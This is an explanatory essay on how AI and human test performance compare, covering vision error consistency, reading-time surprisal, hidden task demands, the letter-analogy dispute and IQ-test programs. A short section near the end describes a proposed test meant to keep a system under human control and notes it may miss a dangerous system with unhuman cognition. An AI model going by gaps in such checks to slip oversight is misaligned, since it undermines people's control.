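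Strong chess programs also play differently from one another. The best versions of Stockfish and Leela chose the same move in only 47% of positions, so a low match with human moves can reflect different ways of playing.

### Which images do people and machines get wrong?

Accuracy in image recognition shows how many images a system gets wrong, but not which ones. Two systems could each miss 20% of the images and have no mistakes in common. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used a measure called error consistency to test whether two observers tend to miss the same images.

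Two observers who are usually right will agree on most images by chance, so the measure has to correct for this. Suppose that observer i is right on a share p_i of the images, observer j is right on a share p_j, and their mistakes are unrelated. The share of images on which they are both right or both wrong will be about

c_exp = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with c_obs, the share on which they were in fact both right or both wrong:

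κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance. For example, if a person is right on 70% of images and a model on 80%, chance alone would make both right on 56% and both wrong on 6%, for a total of 62%. If the actual total is 81%, κ is 0.19 / 0.38, or 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to 16 image-recognition networks and to people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. On the images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people but was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. AlexNet, a less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080 with people. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50.

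The relationship between accuracy and human-likeness depended on the images. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, less consistent on ordinary photographs, and no more consistent on the mixed images or line drawings.

Later models improved much faster in accuracy than in error consistency. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best models matched or exceeded people's accuracy on distorted images. Their mistakes still differed from people's, although the difference was shrinking for some models trained on very large datasets. On a newer set of distorted images, *LAION-C* (2025) reported error consistency (κ) of 0.15 to 0.45 for models and people. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's mistake on a distorted image predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's.

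### The limit on error consistency

Part of this gap comes from the measure itself. A model that never makes a mistake agrees with a person whenever the person is right, so c_obs equals the person's accuracy. The chance overlap c_exp also equals the person's accuracy, so κ is 0, the same score that a model gets if its mistakes are unrelated to people's.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated the best possible trade-off between accuracy and κ for a widely used set of images, on which people average 72% accuracy. A model's κ with people can be at most 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy rises towards 100%, the highest possible κ falls to 0.

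Wolff and colleagues also found that simply blurring the input images made a model more human-like. With the right amount of blur, the κ of OpenCLIP, a large model, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. They think this works because the eye and the early stages of visual processing also filter out fine detail when an image appears only briefly. Both blurring and limiting Stockfish's search made the system worse at its task, but blurring may have succeeded in making it more human-like because only blurring imitated a human limitation.

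The limit does not explain all of the difference, because no model had reached it yet. Models could still improve on both measures, and some have.

### Models that match people on both measures

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on how they group and recognise visual shapes. In one task, a model saw a black silhouette and chose among 16 objects. Ten people in an earlier experiment averaged 71.9% on these silhouettes, with a κ of 0.489 between pairs.

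Of the thirty-four models that were more accurate than the human average, four were also at least as consistent with people as people were with one another. All four were recent commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest κ, at 0.589, and an accuracy of 77.5%. So a model can become more accurate than people at a visual task and still tend to get the same images wrong.

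But more accurate models are not reliably more human-like. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher accuracy than its predecessor, at 81.2%, but a much lower κ, at 0.329. The test used only 80 silhouettes, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Across all 45 models, the rankings by accuracy and by κ had a correlation of 0.38. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model was the less human-like one. Unrelated rankings would be expected to give 50%, so the two measures are related, but too weakly for one to substitute for the other.

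The models were also not consistently human-like across tasks. Those that grouped colours as people do often did not group objects that way, and the correlations between model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

People and models can find opposite kinds of problems difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared human raters with 18 models on short prompts. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms, scoring 76% to the models' 98%, and best on questions about images, scoring 84% to the models' 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People struggled most with logical deduction, which the models nearly always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. The prompt writers were trying to make models fail, and the people and models answered different selections of prompts. The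 order of difficulty is therefore more informative than the scores, and the contrast between people and models might be smaller on ordinary questions.

### Predicting how long people take to read

Reading provides a measure of human-likeness that does not depend on mistakes. People usually spend longer on a word they did not expect. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can calculate how unexpected a word was for the model, a quantity called surprisal:

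surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

Researchers then predict reading times from simple facts such as word length, add the model's surprisal, and measure how much the prediction improves. The larger the improvement, the more closely the model's predictions resemble readers' expectations. Capability here means how well the model predicts the next word.

Early studies found that better language models also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in larger models. They tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They compared the models with reading times from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and 10 people whose eye movements were recorded while they read newspaper editorials.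 In every family and for both sets of readers, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and each larger model fitted them worse than the one before.

The larger models differed from human readers mainly on nouns, adjectives and the names of people and places. A model that has processed a vast amount of text may easily predict a rare name that slows down a reader who has never seen it. The model's predictions are less like the reader's because they are more accurate.

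*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) reconciled the early and later findings by testing models at many points during training. Most models of modern size predicted reading times increasingly well until they had processed about two billion words and word fragments, and then increasingly poorly. Human-likeness would therefore rise with capability in a study of weak models but fall in a study of strong ones. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) ruled out the possibility that large models did badly only because they had already seen the test passages. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the result from reading times to brain scans.

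### Are larger models less human-like inside?

A language model processes text through a series of layers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) argue that the earlier studies were wrong to take predictions only from the last layer. The team converted the intermediate layers' activity into predictions too, for 21 models, and compared the results with 15 sets of human data.

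When each model was compared with people using the layer that matched them best, larger models did at least as well as smaller ones. Early layers corresponded most closely to quick responses, such as how long a reader's eyes first rest on a word, and later layers to slower ones, such as the time people take to choose which of two words continues a sentence. The early layers of a large model may therefore produce something like a reader's first guess, which later layers improve.

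Capability and human-likeness do rise together here, although the comparison somewhat favours large models. They have more layers, and so more chances for one layer to match the human data. The result also concerns what happens inside the model. The larger model is still less human-like when judged only on its final predictions, which are all that most tests measure.

Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer a related explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. A reader's eyes typically leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully worked out how the word fits the sentence. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on how common a word is and which word came just before it. They found that counts of single words and word pairs matched the reading times of 470 people better than counts of longer sequences did. Language models' predictions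 also matched reading times best at about the point in training when they most resembled such counts. If Michaelov and Levy are right, the decline in large models is weak evidence about whether they understand a passage as people do, because reading times mostly reflect a fast and shallow part of reading.

The decline is not universal either. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models of different sizes on the same Chinese text and compared them with three groups of Chinese readers. The largest model best predicted total reading time for people reading a detective novel, while a medium-sized model did best for news reports. For encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model improved the predictions by only about a quarter as much as the smaller ones. Because the models were the same each time, whether human-likeness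 rose with capability depended on the readers and the text.

### Reasons to measure human-likeness anyway

Human-likeness can be worth measuring even if it is a poor guide to capability. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out that some questions have no agreed correct answer, such as whether a joke is funny or an action is morally acceptable. They think developers should compare a model's answers to these questions with the full range of human answers, including how often people disagree and how unsure they are.

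Many benchmarks instead mark one answer as correct. Ying and colleagues took 30 questions from each of nine such benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, dark humour and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark that tests whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. That benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would regularly disagree with most people.

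Comparing models with real people would fix this problem, but the results would still need careful interpretation, because a model could predict the range of human opinion on a moral question without reasoning well about morality. Ying and colleagues also accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive in tasks with correct answers, such as proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

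They also give practical reasons for wanting human-like systems. People find it easier to work with a partner whose behaviour they can anticipate, and a chess tutor that can predict a beginner's mistakes may be more useful than one that only finds the best move. Researchers would also like to try experiments on simulated participants before recruiting real ones.

Centaur is the best-known attempt to simulate a human participant in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model from Meta on the records of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in nearly all of the experiments.

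Some psychologists objected that a system can predict people's choices without working like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall more than 200 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. This is a serious problem for using Centaur as a theory of human memory. It matters less for predicting choices in experiments like those in the training data, as long as researchers check the predictions against real people. Centaur's accuracy measures how well it predicts people's choices, not how well it could do the tasks.

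### When is human-likeness a sign of capability?

If the task is to predict or simulate people, human-likeness is the capability that matters. For other tasks, whether a system becomes more human-like as it improves depends largely on whether it is better or worse than people. If the most common human answer is correct on a share h of the questions, and a system is correct on a larger share a, the system must differ from the most common answer on at least a − h of the questions. For example, if the most common answer is right 72% of the time, a system that is right 95% of the time must differ from it on at least 23% of the questions. A system that is right less than 72% of the time can become more accurate and more human-like at once.

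This fits the rise and fall in how well language models predict reading times, and Leela's early gains. It also helps explain how four models could match people on both measures in the silhouette test. Their accuracy was 76% to 85%, not far above the human average, so they could still make many of the same mistakes as people.

The calculation gives only the smallest possible difference. Systems with different goals or methods can diverge from people much sooner, so a tester who uses human-likeness to track progress should at least compare systems of the same kind, on a task that people still do better than the systems do. Even then, the tester needs a direct measure of success to know when the systems have passed human level. Without one, a human-likeness score can be almost meaningless. Stockfish matched about 40% of human moves both when it looked one move ahead and when it looked fifteen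 ahead, so a tester would need game results to tell which version was stronger.

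## When does failing a human test hide a machine's ability?

A test written for people usually requires several skills besides the one its makers want to measure. The test-taker has to understand the question, keep track of the material and answer in the right form. Nearly all adults can do these things, so the makers seldom check for them. A machine that lacks one of these skills may fail the test even though it has the ability the makers want to measure. The system in the earlier example reasoned well but misread half of the pictures.

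### Why failure is weak evidence of inability

Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers who study language models tend to doubt that passing a test shows real ability, but accept failing one as evidence that the model lacks it.

Millière and Rathkopf think this habit comes from a reasonable wish to avoid anthropomorphic bias, the unjustified crediting of human qualities to a non-human system. The result can be anthropocentric bias, which is judging such a system by human standards without justification and so missing real abilities. One form, mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a successful method because people do not use it. Another, auxiliary oversight, is overlooking the possibility that a bad score had a cause other than a lack of ability, such as an extra task demand, a limit on computation during the test, or interference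 between mechanisms inside the model.

As with the Turing test, a failure is weak evidence of inability if a capable system would probably have failed anyway. Psychologists have long experience of what makes capable people fail tests, but testers have much less experience with each new kind of machine.

### Asking a model about grammar

An extra task demand is a skill that a test requires but is not meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) studied the effect of such demands by testing the same knowledge in two ways. One experiment used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

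Hu and Frank checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. They also showed each model both sentences and asked which was more grammatically correct, with 1 or 2 as the answer. To answer correctly, the model has to understand the question, compare the sentences and link its choice to a number. Similarly, children can recognise a well-formed sentence without being able to explain the rules.

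The study covered 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The grammar test included 650 sentence pairs from a standard collection, and Hu and Frank asked each question twice, reversing the order of the sentences. The models generally scored higher when the researchers compared probabilities than when they asked directly. When asked directly, the Pythia and OLMo models did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A tester who relied only on direct questions would have had almost no evidence that these models knew any grammar.

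The gap between the two methods was larger for smaller models. This effect was barely significant for grammar (p = 0.046) but clearer for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005). It also appeared in number puzzles, where Hu and Frank compared writing an answer with choosing one from a list (p = 0.009). They found no significant effect for trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat.

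Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points in its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier. A demanding test can therefore make an ability seem to emerge at a larger model size or a later date than it did, because a model can have the ability before it learns to handle the question.

Hu and Frank distinguish a purer test, which makes fewer extra demands, from an easier one. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder as arithmetic, while putting the same sums into stories adds reading. Choosing from a list, however, may both remove extra demands and require less of the ability being tested, because a model with only a vague idea of the answer can still prefer it to the alternatives.

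Comparing probabilities also requires access that companies may not give, so Hu and Frank tested only open models. If someone wants a model to proofread, understanding questions about grammar is part of the ability they need.

### Practised people and unpractised models

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) reported a failure that seemed to reveal a deep difference between people and language models. The study used sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). A model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

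The researchers tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Without the words "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb. With three such words added, all four got it wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing, in one type of sentence, where the man was singular but the keys and cabinets were plural. In an earlier study in Italian, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

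As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Andrew Lampinen (2024) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the test sentences with no preparation. When Lampinen gave language models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that people, too, may need some experience with the task before they do well on the hardest sentences.

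The examples may have taught the models the grammar instead of showing them the task, but a few sentences are very little to learn from, and the people had been given considerably more help. The case also shows that removing one demand may not make a test fair. Lakretz and colleagues had already compared probabilities instead of asking the models questions, but the models still had less preparation than the people.

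### Too little computation

Even when a test has no extra demands, a model may fail because it doesn't have enough computation for the task. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to giving someone a hard sum without pen and paper. A standard language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word fragment it produces. If it has to answer immediately, every step must fit within that limit, and theoretical work shows that many problems that take a long sequence of steps do not fit. A model that writes out its reasoning first can use the intermediate results in later steps.

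Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, and users can often choose how much reasoning to allow. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same 600 letter puzzles at different reasoning settings. It solved 89.33% with low effort and 99.17% with high effort, a reduction in errors of about nine-tenths. The average time per puzzle rose only from 9.1 to 11.4 seconds.

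Millière and Rathkopf give an example that does not depend on written reasoning. They used an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before it answers. The model had to fill in the missing word in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and had to get larger jars because something was too big. Its top choice was "jars" after only a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. This single sentence illustrates the effect but does not show how common it is.

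The harness, the software around a model during a test, can hold the model back in similar ways, as happens on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. In all these cases, a score measures the model's performance under particular conditions. The lower score is the relevant one for a user who cannot afford more computation, but it is a poor estimate of what the model can do when someone pays for more.

### Interference inside the model

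A model may also fail a test because something else inside it disrupts a good method it has learned. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

One example is a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. The network memorised answers from its training examples and also developed a general method that works for any such sum. For a while, the memorised answers interfered with the general method on new sums. Its scores on these sums improved fully only after further training had removed the memorised answers.

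Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers can isolate the general method in a network in this state and show that it works, even when something else suppresses its output. This is a good reason to believe that the method exists, but a network that cannot use it reliably still gets sums wrong, so one could object that it is simply not very good at modular addition. Whether the method exists matters more for predicting later performance. If it does, a little more training could produce a large improvement, with no sign of it in earlier test scores.

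The evidence for interference comes from networks that learned one narrow task. Large language models contain many more mechanisms, and it is much harder to show that one of them is hiding another.

### The dispute over letter strings

When a machine fails a test, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the ability being tested or the test also requires something else, as a long dispute about analogies shows. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle, and Webb and colleagues concluded that it had developed the ability to reason by analogy.

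Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on similar puzzles in its training data. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) had proposed testing for this by changing a task's usual assumptions while keeping its logic, for example by asking for sums in base 9. A system with a general method should do about as well as before. *Response* (Hodel and West, 2023) applied the idea to the letter puzzles, using a made-up alphabet that began x y l k w.

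Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with 28 alphabets in which 2 to 20 letters had moved, plus others made of symbols. They also tested number grids with one missing entry. The gap was always at the bottom right in the original grids, and they moved it to other positions. The letter scores in the table are for the simplest puzzles and include the normal alphabet.

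| Test-taker | Letter puzzles, all alphabets | Grids, original gap | Grids, moved gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 71.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 81.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 81.0% | 47.7% |

People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell sharply on unfamiliar ones. On harder letter puzzles, people and models both did badly. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked the robustness of human analogy-making.

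Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. In their version, q a h v becomes q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet, v is the 16th letter and m is the 18th, so the last letter moves two places. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t. People can run a finger along the printed alphabet, but GPT-4 was bad at finding positions in a list. When Webb and colleagues asked it how far apart two letters were, for distances of up to two places, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

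The researchers then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The model used code to look up each letter's position without being told to, and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles. The code-running version solved 22.5% when told not to use code, so nothing else about that version explained the improvement. Written reasoning without code helped somewhat but left GPT-4 well below people.

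In an earlier version of the paper by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), GPT-4 had code available but still failed nine of ten puzzles in which it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places on. In those nine, it did not use code to find the distance and wrongly assumed it was one place. It did use code in the puzzle it solved.

### What would settle the dispute?

Lewis and Mitchell argue that the puzzles don't require counting, only an understanding of what "the next letter" means in the new alphabet. GPT-4 showed this understanding by naming the letter after a given letter correctly every time, and the letter before it at least 97% of the time. Millière and Rathkopf side with Webb and colleagues, because a solver must at least keep track of how many steps to take. Both sides have a point, since GPT-4 could find a neighbouring letter when asked for one, but a puzzle may require several such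 steps before the model writes anything.

The experiment with code cannot settle the question, because code both does the counting and turns an unfamiliar string of letters into a familiar kind of number sequence. In the example above, q a h v becomes 13, 14, 15, 16. Webb and colleagues accept this description but argue that people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 came up with this approach by itself.

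A better experiment would remove the counting and keep the strange letters. Next to each puzzle, researchers could print a list showing which letters are one and two places away from each letter. GPT-4 should then do about as well as it did with code if counting was its problem, but still do badly if it depended on familiar material.

Researchers can also look for new kinds of analogy that need no counting, such as the grids with a moved gap. The results on these grids count against Webb and colleagues' explanation, because GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7% even though it could say where the gap was in all nine positions. A model trained to continue text may be at a disadvantage when the gap is in the middle, but that explanation is different from counting and would need its own test. In support of their view, Webb and colleagues point to puzzles that link letters to ordinary words,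 such as "cold cool warm". They designed these puzzles to be unlike anything online, and language models could solve them.

Evidence from inside the models would also help. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports mechanisms one would expect if the models represent rules separately from particular symbols. Researchers would still have to show that such a mechanism is active in the failed puzzles and that a counting error spoils its result.

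The original failure matters less now that some newer models can solve these puzzles. In tests by Long and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 99.17% of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles with one-letter steps and 97.33% of those with two-letter steps. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, solved 58.67% and 29.50%. People in the earlier study averaged 51.5% on the puzzles with two-letter steps. Language models are therefore not inherently unable to solve these puzzles, though the results do little to explain why GPT-4 failed. The puzzles had also been public for some time, so newer models may have seen them in training.

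### Fair tests for different species

Psychologists who study babies and animals have dealt with such problems for decades. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that AI researchers should borrow their methods and make "species-fair" comparisons, in which neither humans nor machines fail because of limits unrelated to the ability being tested.

One of Firestone's examples is what babies know about gravity. Babies drop their favourite toys and seem unconcerned about what will happen to them. This could mean that they don't expect objects to fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised. Looking at an object requires much less of babies than handling it.

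Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each with a case from image recognition:

- Researchers can give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat can make a network label it a dog, even when people see no change. One team looked for changes that would still fool networks after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. The resulting pictures looked doglike to people too, and people who saw them briefly called them dogs.
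- They can give people a machine's limitation. Some networks label certain meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they can only choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- They can give each its own materials. In one study, people's accuracy dropped suddenly when a fragment of a picture became too small, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually. The researchers had chosen the fragments to suit people. With fragments chosen to suit the networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

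These studies asked whether machines see as people do, but their methods also apply to tests of capability. Using different materials risks making one version easier, so the tester has to check for this. A safer method is to test the same ability in several formats, such as text, pictures, multiple choice and written answers. If a machine fails in only one format, this suggests that the format demands something besides the ability being tested. Failure in every format is better evidence that the machine lacks the ability.

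Animal studies also show why an overall score can be misleading. *Decision-making flexibility in New Caledonian crows, young children and adult humans* compares how several species choose tools. Crows did well in the condition that tested motivation but poorly in the one that tested whether they understood which tool would work. Orangutans in an earlier study showed the opposite pattern, a difference that a single score for tool use would have hidden.

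The human side of a comparison also needs checking. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other species or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* cites the example of bending a wire into a hook, which researchers assumed was simple for people until someone tested it. It also argues that people should take virtual versions of animal tests too, because reaction times or unfamiliar controls may make them harder than the originals.

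Millière and Rathkopf recommend also studying a model's internal mechanisms when its behaviour leaves the cause of a failure unclear. If researchers find a working mechanism that another process suppresses, the model has more ability than its score suggests. But they warn that something in a network can look like a useful mechanism yet have little effect on what the network does. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the mechanism and see whether the model's answers change.

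### Can every failure be excused?

A defender of a machine could respond to each failure by naming something else the test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. If no result could count against the machine, the claim that it has the ability would be empty.

Animal psychologists have faced the same objection. Euan Macphail held that differences in test conditions might explain why one species outperforms another. The review *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* largely agrees and concludes that vertebrate species differ in degree but not in kind. A critic could say that this view has not been refuted only because nobody can control every test condition.

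Sometimes a failure is blamed on something other than a missing ability, and testing shows that the explanation is probably wrong. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, and one explanation was that they have the wrong vocal tract. If that were the only obstacle, a chimpanzee should be able to learn a language that does not need a voice. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar, which made it much more likely that he lacked the ability itself.

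Firestone describes a similar case in machines. Researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them scored at or near chance. For one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Sharper eyesight could not explain why people did better, the networks chose between the same two answers as people, and even ducklings can do comparable tasks.

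Later work narrowed even this conclusion. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that networks might not need feedback connections for visual reasoning, contrary to earlier suggestions. Firestone considers the networks' solution inefficient and brute-force. Their failure is therefore better evidence of how efficiently they learn than of what they could ever learn.

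The arithmetic of the earlier picture example offers another check on an excuse. Under the same assumptions, a system that does the extra step correctly in a share d of the problems, and would solve a share a of them if someone did that step for it, has an expected score of

s = a × d

A system that scores 24% and does the extra step correctly 30% of the time should therefore score about 80% with help on that step, because 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. If it scores only 35% with help, the extra step explains a small part of the failure. If a system with the same 24% score does the step correctly 90% of the time, help could raise its score to no more than about 27%, so the step explains almost none of the failure.

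To be acceptable, then, an excuse must name the extra demand before the new test and predict four things:

- The system does badly when the tester measures the extra skill alone.
- Its score rises when the tester removes the demand and leaves the rest of the problem as hard as before.
- The rise occurs mainly in problems that need the extra skill.
- The same help does much less for a system that lacks the ability.

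The last prediction guards against help that gives away the answer, such as the cues questioners unknowingly gave the horse Clever Hans. The third also requires a difference between problems, which is more informative than a difference between overall scores. *Linear and Non-Linear Visual Feature Learning in Rat and Humans* makes this point using two visual tasks. Rats had the higher final score on one and people on the other, but the researchers gave little weight to the overall gap between species because it depended heavily on when they stopped testing.

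Webb and colleagues' explanation meets this standard fairly well. GPT-4 was bad at judging distances between letters, its score rose when it could use code, and many of its remaining errors occurred where it had not used code to find the distance. But the formula does not fit all the puzzles. GPT-4 solved 21.7% without code although it judged distances correctly only 10.8% of the time, so it must have solved some puzzles in another way. One type requires only deleting a repeated letter, which needs no counting. The explanation is weakest on the second prediction, because turning letters into numbers may have made the rest of the puzzle more familiar.

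Testers can measure newer models' counting ability separately. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan ask models to count repeated symbols in longer and longer lists until the models fail. With such a measure for many models, researchers could check whether those that count badly gain the most from help with counting.

### Missed abilities can be missed hazards

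A test that hides a useful ability can hide a dangerous one in the same way.

*An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (Jilk, 2021) proposes a safety test that treats failure as strong evidence against human-level cognition. A promising system might start with an estimated 10% to 20% chance of having human-level cognition. Testers then give it new problems that most people can solve. A good result raises the estimate moderately, but a very poor result lowers it sharply. Jilk argues that a system without a major human ability would have a blind spot that people could use to keep control of it.

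Each problem in Jilk's protocol is a page-sized image, so a system that reads images badly could fail many problems it would otherwise solve. It might still be able to find weaknesses in computer networks, which it can do with text alone. Jilk acknowledges that the protocol will not necessarily detect a dangerous system whose cognition is unlike people's, so a low score does not show that such a system is safe.

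How much a mistake matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company deciding whether to give a model a job should test it under the conditions of that job, and the reason for a failure matters little. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with an attack should give it the examples, computing time and software that a determined attacker could supply. GPT-4 solved about a fifth of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles without running code, but it matched people when it could run code, a feature OpenAI already offered its customers.

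## When does passing a human test overstate a machine's ability?

A human test overstates a machine's ability when the machine gets the right answers in a way people rarely or never use. A person who does well on an intelligence test has probably reasoned well and will probably do well at many other things. A machine with the same score may have seen the questions before or run a program that can do nothing else.

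### Why a score predicts more about a person than about a program

In Raven's matrices, a well-known intelligence test, the solver sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks the shape that completes the pattern. Psychologists use the test because people who do well on it also tend to do well on other mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) traces this observation to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who in 1904 proposed a single underlying factor, g, to explain it. A factor of this kind typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores and also predicts their job performance and education.

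A test's loading is the strength of its link to g. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. With loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, the correlation is 0.56, so someone who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the first test should score about 1.1 above average on the second. This prediction works because both scores depend partly on a common factor in the person. A program written to solve matrices lacks that factor, so it could beat nearly everyone at matrices and still be unable to answer any vocabulary questions.

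Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that testers are nearly always trying to predict something. Universities, for example, use entrance exams to predict how students will do later. A test can predict well for one kind of test-taker and be useless for another. Burden's example is a dog that gets no marks on a written intelligence test because it cannot read. The matrix program has the opposite problem, because its score suggests abilities it lacks.

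### An IQ score from 960 lines of code

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a real program of this type. Pritika Sanghi wrote it as an undergraduate project, in about 960 lines of Perl code. It used keywords to identify the type of question, then applied fixed rules. For number sequences, it checked for a few common patterns, such as adding the same amount each time. Other questions asked for letters that complete one word and begin another, such as "wi..nt" (one answer is "se", for "wise" and "sent"). For these, the program searched a list of 25,143 words.

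The program took 12 IQ tests and scored between 59 and 112.5, with an average of 96.27. The average for people is about 100. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that emphasised general knowledge and language.

These scores are somewhat generous. Someone had to retype most of the questions in a format the program could read. The program also could not attempt picture questions or matrices, so Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks that random guessing would earn on average. A better program could avoid these problems and still only answer IQ questions, whereas a person with an IQ of 96 can usually hold a conversation and learn a job.

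In 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI developers to put their systems through a new set of IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that IQ tests take for granted many skills that nearly all people share. The previous section described a capable machine that failed because it lacked such a skill, but a machine can also pass without one, since no question tests it.

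Detterman's panel could have chosen questions that the Perl program could not answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo expected that developers would then improve the program and the panel would have to find harder questions, year after year. They compared the result to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Such a test separates people from the machines of the day, but it does not measure how intelligent either is.

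François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers who know what kinds of questions a test contains can work out a general solution themselves and write it into the program. The score then mostly reflects the developers' intelligence.

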